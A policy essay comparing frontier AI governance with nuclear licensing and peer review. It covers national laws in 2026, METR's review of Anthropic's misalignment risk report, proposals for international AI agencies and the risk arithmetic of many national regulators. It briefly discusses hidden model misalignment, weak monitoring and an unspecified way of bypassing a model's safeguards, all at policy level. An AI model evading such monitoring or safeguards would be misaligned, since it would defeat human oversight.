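A nuclear regulator can refuse to license a reactor, but as of December 2026 no government requires a company to obtain a licence before it trains a frontier AI model. Only China's rules come close to requiring one before release.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In China, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials test the model before registering it, so registration works much like permission. But they mainly check for politically sensitive output, and the rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

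The European Union has the broadest powers over the models themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Their developers must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and impose fines. As a last resort, it can order a model off the European market, much as a nuclear regulator can close a running plant, but it has no say in whether a developer builds the model.

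The United States has reduced its federal oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and by late October 2026 Congress had passed no replacement. California's law, milder than the bill its governor vetoed in 2024, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A federal law could override such state rules. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic, a variation on a proposed Frontier Act, would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

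Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Private organisations carry out much of the remaining outside review, also by agreement. One is METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had issued the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and the section METR reviewed concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and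 called their review "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic argues that its models probably lack the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about is unlikely to do much damage. It also considers severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely. If dangerous behaviour occurred anyway, Anthropic argues, safeguards such as monitoring and restricted computing environments would probably limit the harm.

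METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. This gives little reassurance about future models, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

METR found that Anthropic's report was far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a more dangerous model. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

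Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October. Six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

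Giving reviewers more access did not make the published record equally open. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

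METR's review of a company most resembles the OSART and WANO reviews of individual nuclear plants, though METR publishes its findings and WANO does not. IRRS missions review regulators, but foreign officials do not visit the European Commission's AI Office or China's internet regulator to check whether either has enough staff, money and independence.

METR also had to use Anthropic's own thresholds, and Anthropic had changed the one for automated research since its previous risk report. An IRRS team, by contrast, measures a regulator against IAEA standards that the regulator did not write alone. No regulator has to act on METR's findings either. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and Anthropic was free to decide how to respond.

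### Two meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, the UN secretary-general and the Pope were among those who suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. The comparison conflates two jobs that the agency keeps separate, safeguards and safety. Under a safeguards system, international inspectors with treaty rights would check that nobody was secretly training a prohibited AI model or hiding the computing power to do so. Under a safety system, national regulators would decide whether each AI model was safe enough, and foreign regulators would review how well they did this.

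Safeguards inspectors look for cheating, while safety reviewers look for poor regulation, which can occur even in an honest country.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. It names ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. These list several of the agency's functions, including safety standards, technical research and cooperation, but verification is the dominant concern in the literature on international institutions and agreements. Several researchers want to control advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium, an idea that comes from nuclear safeguards.

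The safety model appears mainly in the group on domestic rules, the newest of the four. Its authors study regulators such as the American NRC and recommend similar tools for AI:

- a single oversight body with technical expertise and a clear mandate;
- a duty on developers to show that risks stay below a limit set in advance;
- reporting and investigation of incidents and near misses;
- rules on who pays after a disaster, such as compulsory insurance.

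The literature therefore draws mostly on international nuclear governance for verification and mostly on national governance for safety regulation. Foreign review of national regulators falls between the two, and Hatz's account of the 43 works mentions neither the Convention on Nuclear Safety nor its peer reviews.

Among the works Hatz covers, Cha (2024) comes closest to this model because it looks for lessons in the IAEA's safety regulation. Hatz groups Cha with writers who value the agency's work on common standards and cooperation, an approach that would leave licensing to national authorities. But Cha also warns that software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material, and that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hatz does not describe Cha as proposing compulsory reviews or a penalty for a bad one.

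### Who would license and who would review

Four more detailed proposals call for different international arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to check national regulators and developers. A panel of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, prefers a platform under the United Nations. The British government has proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, and Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty.

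| Proposal | Who would license | Who would review | What would be compulsory | What would follow a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | National regulators | The agency, by audits and later inspections | Certification, for states that import advanced chips | Loss of access to the chips |
| UN platform | National governments, through testing and certification | The platform, partly by peer review | Treaty duties, added gradually | Damage to the state's reputation |
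| Manchester Compact | Nobody, so far | Independent experts, who would check developers | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Conditional treaty | An international network could stop development | The same network, by audits | Audits above a computing threshold | A pause in development |

Belfield's plan starts with national rules that become stricter in stages. A developer would first notify its government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. The company would have to make a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do. Regulators would also audit data centres and could demand further tests or safeguards before a model's release. These steps resemble the stages of a reactor licence.

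The international agency would write common standards, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and spread the benefits of AI to countries without their own frontier developers. Its leverage would come from a separate agreement on chips. States whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import the advanced chips needed for frontier models, a sanction that nuclear peer review has never had.

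Belfield sometimes mixes up the IAEA's safety and safeguards work, describing the agency as monitoring the safety of power plants to ensure compliance with safeguards. Belfield's proposal is much stronger than nuclear safety review, because it would apply the inspection rights of the safeguards system to safety.

Trager and colleagues (2023), whom Belfield discusses, propose an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Other states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from an uncertified country. The focus on jurisdictions is closer to the IRRS than Belfield's proposal, which would mainly monitor companies and data centres. But to certify a jurisdiction, the organisation would have to judge whether its regulator was good enough, which IRRS teams avoid by giving advice without a pass mark.

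**The UN platform.** *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (World Internet Conference, 2025) is the only one of the four proposals to name the Convention on Nuclear Safety as a model for peer review. It appeared as a preprint in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the panel, and contributors came from companies such as Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. Governments would test and certify high-risk AI systems. A UN platform would combine the Convention's peer review with ideas from aviation, climate science and public health.

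The panel would evaluate how well states took part and complied, and link the results to their international reputation. Parties to the Convention have relied on the same pressure since 1996, yet some repeatedly file no report. The panel also wants states to be able to suspend hazardous research quickly in an emergency, but leaves open who could order this. Its table of lessons groups the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention under "nuclear safety" and describes the combination as coercive and cooperative. Almost all the coercion comes from the Treaty's safeguards, so a platform that borrowed only the Convention's peer review would have almost none of it.

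Burnham announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks, and the public can be confident that AI does good. The announcement mentions no licences or penalties.

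The third guardrail would make reviews like METR's a shared expectation among the world's largest economies, which would be an advance if governments made access compulsory. But it applies to developers, not to the governments that oversee them. Under the announcement, other countries could also draw on the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, much as new nuclear regulators get technical help from the IAEA. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

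Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would go beyond peer review. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance above a set amount of training computation. The network could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. No state has given an international body that power over its individual reactor projects. The treaty might be quicker than a reviewer's advice to a reluctant government, but that government would first have to accept an outside veto.

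### Objections to the nuclear model

In a 2023 piece for the British think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued that nuclear governance was the wrong model for AI. Belfield counts them among several critics and sorts the criticisms into three: states do not agree on the risks, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA itself has failed. According to Hatz, Wasil (2024) makes the related points that the agency has had trouble with enforcement and that there has been no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Wasil is not against international control as such, and in 2023 Wasil and Andrea Miotti proposed a treaty that would cap the computing power used for training.

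The argument about software is strongest against safeguards. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Belfield replies that training one takes huge data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in making those chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59. This is a good answer while frontier training needs that much hardware, but Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. Hardware controls also don't help once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because no regulator can recall the copies. The argument is weaker against peer review, because reviewers would examine a regulator's laws, staff and decisions, which are no harder to inspect for AI than for reactors.

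Disagreement about risk is a bigger problem for the safety model, because reviewers need agreed requirements to measure a regulator against. Belfield answers that major governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new generation of models will supply the missing evidence. But Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Two years later the institute still said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Reviewers could still check whether a regulator had enough money, legal powers and independence from the industry, because those questions do not depend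 on the science of testing.

Belfield defends the IAEA's record by arguing that most assessments credit the agency with success in building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. None of these is reactor safety, so the defence supports an international inspectorate for computing power better than it supports peer review, whose results have been much more mixed.

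Other critics in Hatz's review point out that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. The World Internet Conference's panel agrees, noting that negotiations last years while models change every month or week. It recommends regular updates to standards and mutual recognition of test results between countries. Belfield expects the proposed institutions to take years or decades to build, but would begin with national rules, which a government can pass alone. National regulators would then deal with each new model, and the foreign reviewers would only have to keep up with changes in regulation. Even that may be hard, since the NRC's 18-month rewrite of its rules fell between two review meetings.

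## Whether peer-reviewed national licensing would be enough for frontier AI

Six conditions have helped national licensing with peer review work tolerably well for reactors. Regulators share technical standards, reactors change slowly, and many states have competent regulators. An accident does most of its harm in the state that licensed the plant, governments have little reason to compete over safety, and the industry can learn from its accidents. Reactors do not meet all six conditions perfectly, but frontier AI falls short on every one to varying degrees, so an exact copy of the nuclear arrangement would probably not be enough.

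### Standards that reviewers could apply

An IRRS team can measure a regulator against published requirements. For frontier AI, governments have done little more than decide which models to examine closely, mostly based on the amount of computation used in training. Belfield explains that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so computation serves as a rough proxy for danger. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine, but not which to refuse. Several authors in Hatz's review add that developers cannot fully see how a model reaches its output, and that the goal of "safety" may be ambiguous.

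A US order of 12 June 2026 illustrates the problem. The government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

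The government may have had a good reason. But without an agreed standard for how well a model's safeguards must resist such techniques, outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed a reasonable test or whether a competitor's model would have passed it. Foreign reviewers would have had no standard to judge the decision against, though they could still have checked the officials' legal authority, expertise and independence.

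### Three years between reviews

The Convention's next review meeting is in April 2029, three years after the last. That interval is tolerable for reactors, which run for decades on much the same design. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, shows how much AI can change in less than 18 months.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that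 scored 41.3%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports scores of about 21% each for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If AI regulators had followed the Convention's calendar, their national reports for the April 2026 meeting would have been due on 1 September 2025, when the best agents could complete about one project in 40. A regulator's report on its handling of the November 2026 model would not be due until about September 2028, and its peers would not review it at a meeting until April 2029, 29 months after the model's release.

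The index measures paid work rather than danger, covers a limited range of tasks, and cannot keep growing at this rate because scores cannot exceed 100%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. These are good reasons not to predict mass unemployment from the index, but much weaker reasons for a three-year interval, because a model that can finish two-fifths of the projects by itself can also do more damage if it is misused or malfunctions.

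The speed of change also affects national regulators' workload. Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies would carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. But companies also upgrade models between large runs. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by 9 November. Belfield also cites an estimate that by 2030 training runs could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, an increase as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

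Foreign reviewers would examine the regulator, not each model. A review every few years would be enough to keep up with the regulator's laws, budget and conflict-of-interest rules, which change slowly. But its tests, its thresholds for extra scrutiny and its staff's skills could be out of date within months, and these would largely determine whether it could recognise a dangerous model.

### The regulators themselves

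Even long-established nuclear regulators struggle to find staff. In April 2026 the parties to the Convention listed ageing workforces, recruitment and passing on expertise among their common problems. Stable funding is essential to a regulator's independence, according to the IAEA's summary report.

Governments have only begun to build the equivalent bodies for AI. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years. It advises the government and is not backed by AI-specific regulation, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Under an agreement between Anthropic and the Australian government, the institute is to evaluate models jointly with the company, which investors valued at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round. Britain's institute has much more experience, but it also has no licensing powers. Much of the remaining expertise belongs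 to the developers and a few private evaluators such as METR.

Scarce public expertise would go further if private auditors checked a company's governance and security under public supervision, while the public body itself tested models for the most serious dangers. Hatz finds this arrangement in several proposals. Money and time could fix the shortage of expertise more easily than the other shortfalls. Peer review can also help most here, since a new regulator can learn from foreign colleagues how to organise inspections or protect its budget.

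### Who bears the harm

A government that licenses a bad reactor usually hurts its own people most. Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders, but people near the plant suffered most, and the 160,000 people who left their homes after Fukushima lived in Japan. Voters therefore have a direct interest in a strict regulator, though they don't always get one, as in Japan.

Frontier AI weakens this link. A company can offer a model in most countries on the day it is released, and someone in one country can use it to attack another. Belfield describes risks including help with cyber-weapons and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Theft could spread these dangers further, because the country where a developer is based cannot contain the damage once someone has copied the model. In 2024 no developer met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research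 organisation, so none could be expected to stop organised cybercriminals or dishonest employees.

The host country's strict decisions also affect other countries. One government's June order led customers everywhere to lose two models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to plan for similar interruptions. The Convention gives a reactor's neighbours a right to be consulted, but no equivalent treaty covers a foreign company's release of a model that a country's citizens will use or that others might use against them.

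### Rivalry over safety

Nuclear operators in different countries rarely compete for the same customers, so they lose little by sharing what they learn from incidents. An accident anywhere can also turn the public against all of them, so everyone usually benefits when a foreign reactor becomes safer. Rivalry still sometimes interferes with cooperation. Reactor manufacturers lobbied over the Swiss amendment, and the war in Ukraine overshadowed the 2026 review meeting. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026), described long and hard-fought debates over the meeting's summary report, which the parties adopted only after Swiss mediation.

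Rivalry is much stronger in AI. The Lowy Institute argues that no single company or country can easily slow down, because it would expect its competitors to gain. In a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), summarised by Hatz, spending more on safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when the competitors are closely matched. If the model is right, reviewers who helped improve safety techniques might not reduce the risk unless licences also limited what companies could release.

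Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple advice was easier to share than help with complex technology, which required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Frontier AI is an extreme case because evidence about how well a model works can also help a competitor build one. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's published study for this reason.

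### Learning from accidents

Chernobyl led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and Fukushima led to Japan's new regulator and the European stress tests. AI developers have an advantage because a model can fail thousands of times in a test without hurting anyone, whereas nobody can repeatedly melt a full-size reactor core. Regulators could learn a lot from frequent small failures before a large one occurs.

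But regulators and competing developers can learn only from failures they hear about. The European Union and California require some reports of serious incidents, but the technique that led to the June order shows how little may become public. Ortega (2025), also in Hatz's review, recommends that developers decide in advance which types of event they will report. Otherwise a company would have to classify an embarrassing failure after it happened, when it had an obvious reason to call it minor. Learning from failures also assumes that some warning comes before a catastrophe, and that people can recover from the catastrophe.

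### How the number of regulators affects the risk

Because AI harm can easily cross borders, the least careful regulator matters to everyone. If each of N national regulators has a probability p of missing a catastrophe in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses a catastrophe that year is 1−(1−p)^N.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 31% with 37 regulators, the number of parties to the Convention with nuclear power plants, and 3% with three. Nobody has measured p for AI, so the 1% is only illustrative. It is much too high for reactors, because at that rate 37 states would have a catastrophe about every three years. One accident like Fukushima in the 40 years since Chernobyl, among roughly 30 states with running reactors, would suggest a p of about 0.08%, although a single event is a poor basis for an estimate.

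The regulators' independence is also only an assumption. They may use the same tests, read the same research and rely on the same experts, and so make some of the same mistakes. In the table, each regulator's risk stays at about 1% a year, but the portion they share varies.

| How the regulators' errors are related | 37 regulators | Three regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 31% | 3% |
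| Half of each regulator's risk comes from an error that all of them make together | 17% | 2% |
| All errors shared | 1% | 1% |

Shared errors make a year with at least one miss less likely, but they make it more likely that several regulators miss together. With 37 regulators, the expected number of misses is 0.37 a year in every row. In the last row, misses happen only when every regulator approves the same kind of dangerous model. The percentages in the table matter most for a harm that one model could spread worldwide, but the expected number also matters for harms that add up country by country.

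Peer review is also less useful when foreign experts share a blind spot with the people they review, because they will approve the same mistake. The 2007 team in Japan found TEPCO's plans for severe accidents unremarkable partly because other countries' operators made similar assumptions. Review reduces the risk most when reviewers have different training or use different tests.

The regulators are unlikely to be equally good. If 36 of them each had a 0.1% chance of a miss in a given year and the last had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one miss would be 13% a year. Making the last one as good as the others would cut that to under 4%, while making the other 36 perfect would only cut it to 10%.

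### The case for the nuclear model

Few states host frontier developers, so the number of national regulators that matter for AI may be closer to three than to 37. Belfield expected that international governance could focus on five to ten very large companies, as long as training needed enormous data centres. A few good national regulators could then cover most of the danger, and their counterparts abroad could review each one far more closely than a Convention country group reviews its members. The main exception is models that developers release for anyone to download.

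Governments might also accept national licensing with peer review. It requires much less of them than a world licensing body would, and 98 parties have joined the Convention on that basis. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) attribute the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan to its suspicion that the United States wanted to lock in its nuclear lead (Hatz reviews their argument). A world licensing body for AI would probably raise the same suspicion in whichever country was behind.

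Secrets are easier to protect when a national regulator examines the model and foreign reviewers examine the regulator. The reviewers can learn how the regulator reached a decision without seeing the company's code. This matters to governments as well as companies, since a rival state's experts would be unwelcome in a laboratory working on military technology.

Peer review also builds skill, as the technical exchanges and new inspection powers in Japan and Europe showed. In 2024, Belfield listed a network of institutes from ten countries and the EU, which gives governments a starting point for AI. China was not a member but had committed to setting up its own institute.

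An international licensing body could be slower than a national one and no more independent. The June order took effect on the day the company received it, and delegates from dozens of countries seem unlikely to act as quickly. An international body would also need powerful states to enforce its refusals. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives two cautionary examples from other fields. The international deal on Iran's nuclear programme took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can begin a special inspection at 12 hours' notice, but when it found Syria in violation, Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

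Any regulator can be captured, but an international body would concentrate the risk. It would have to recruit many of its experts from the few companies and countries that understand frontier models. If it became too close to them, every country would rely on the same bad judgement, as in the last row of the table. With national regulators, one could still refuse what another has approved.

### The case against it

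Reactor regulation improved partly because people survived its failures. The 2007 mission told Japan to give its inspectors free access to plants, and Japan did so only after a disaster, the creation of a new regulator and a second mission. If the first major AI failure killed a large share of humanity or removed people's ability to correct AI systems, there could be no second mission. Peer pressure that takes ten years to work would then be of little use, as would a good record of resolving reviewers' recommendations.

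The advantage of having few regulators also shrinks over time. If three regulators each have a 1% chance of a miss per year, the chance of at least one miss in ten years is 26%. Societies accept such cumulative risks for many technologies because they can recover and tighten the rules afterwards. They would have to set a far stricter limit for a harm they could not recover from.

States also gain from leniency. The country that hosts a successful developer gets tax revenue, jobs and perhaps military advantage, while people everywhere share the risk. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally and a government cares only about its own people, a country with 4% of the world's population, about the American share, would count only 4% of the harm. It could rationally approve a model whose expected harm to the world was many times its benefits.

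Governments are not purely selfish, and a strict regulator can help a country's companies by making foreign customers trust them. But strictness can also hurt those companies. After the June order, Fortune reported that further restrictions like it could make investors doubt whether Anthropic would stay at the cutting edge. Countries have less to gain from reactors than from frontier AI, yet when the United States wanted more reactors built, it gave the White House more control over its nuclear regulator, and its peers could not stop it.

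The speed of the June order is limited support for national licensing, because it shows only that a government can act quickly against a domestic developer on security grounds. The same government might still license a model that mainly endangered foreigners, or one that its own armed forces wanted.

Reactors and frontier AI differ most in whether warnings will come in time. If dangerous AI models first cause limited damage, national regulators can tighten their rules and peers can spread the lesson, much as they have with reactors. If a model could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed a serious problem, peer advice would come too late to prevent it. METR's finding that the risk was low in July 2026 supports relying on peer-reviewed national licensing for now, but not after several more generations of AI models. Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on the Convention,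 so they would need to start on anything stronger while the risk is still low.

### Stronger forms of peer review

Governments could keep licensing in national hands and still remove several of the weaknesses that reactors have exposed.

**Compulsory reviews** would cover states that avoid scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. Japan does not appear to have asked for a follow-up to its 2007 mission, and no IRRS team has examined how the United States licenses new reactors. The EU already requires its members to invite a review every ten years, but that would be far too slow for AI. A treaty could instead require a review every year and after certain events, such as a major change to a country's AI rules or a training run ten times larger than its previous largest. Requiring reviews would matter most for the weakest regulator, which accounts for most of the total risk in the example with one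 bad regulator. Reviewers could still misjudge what they saw, as they did in Tokyo.

Unlike the Convention's closed country review reports, published findings would let citizens and other governments see which regulator had which problem. The European topical reviews show that reports can name the installations at fault without driving governments away. For AI, reviewers should be able to publish without the host's permission, after giving it a chance to correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker. Publication would probably make hosts less frank in their self-assessments, so it works best when reviewers have other sources of information.

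Regulators should have deadlines for answering peer reviewers' criticism. Under the Convention, a country can take three years to report progress on a finding. An AI regulator could have, say, 30 days to accept a finding and set a date for the remedy, or to reject it and publish its reasons. Under such a rule, Japan's government could still have refused to change its inspection law, but it would have had to refuse openly in 2007. Regulators would also need a faster procedure for models already in use, because a company may upgrade a model twice in five months.

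Access to models would help reviewers detect false or incomplete evidence. At Hamaoka, neither Japan's regulator nor the foreign teams discovered that Chubu Electric had used earthquake data selectively. Reviewers of frontier AI could choose a few models without warning, rerun a sample of the developer's safety tests and compare the results with those the regulator had accepted. This is easier than checking a reactor, since a reviewer can test a model from a supervised terminal without receiving a copy. Some tests need deeper access, such as to the model's internal workings or to versions without safeguards, which would carry more risk of leaks.

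The Lowy Institute points out that inspectors from a country with frontier developers might go easy on their own companies or spy on competitors. It proposes that countries without frontier developers, such as Australia, help build the checks, but admits that China would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral. Mixed teams from several countries without frontier developers would be more credible, although people who had worked on frontier models would have to train them.

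**Loss of market access** after a bad review would add the penalty that the Convention lacks. In the closest nuclear precedent, the EU made applicants for membership close their early Soviet-designed reactors. Belfield's plan to withhold advanced chips could influence a country that imports them, but not the United States, which is home to leading chip designers and AI developers and has already shown it can cut off others. A large market could put more pressure on American companies by refusing to buy models approved by a regulator that had failed its review. The EU can already order a model withdrawn from its market, but it would lose the use of that model and might face trade retaliation.

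A ban on sales would also not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. A country would need the power to stop training or internal use, and other countries would need inspectors who could tell whether it had used that power. Such inspections would go beyond peer review and be closer to nuclear safeguards.

Penalties such as lost export markets would also give regulators a reason to hide their faults during a review, and an IRRS mission depends heavily on the host describing them honestly. The nuclear system partly avoids this problem by keeping safeguards inspectors separate from safety reviewers. AI oversight could do the same, with one team that advises regulators in confidence and another that has access to models, publishes its findings and can trigger penalties. The first team would still need a duty to tell the second about any immediate danger.
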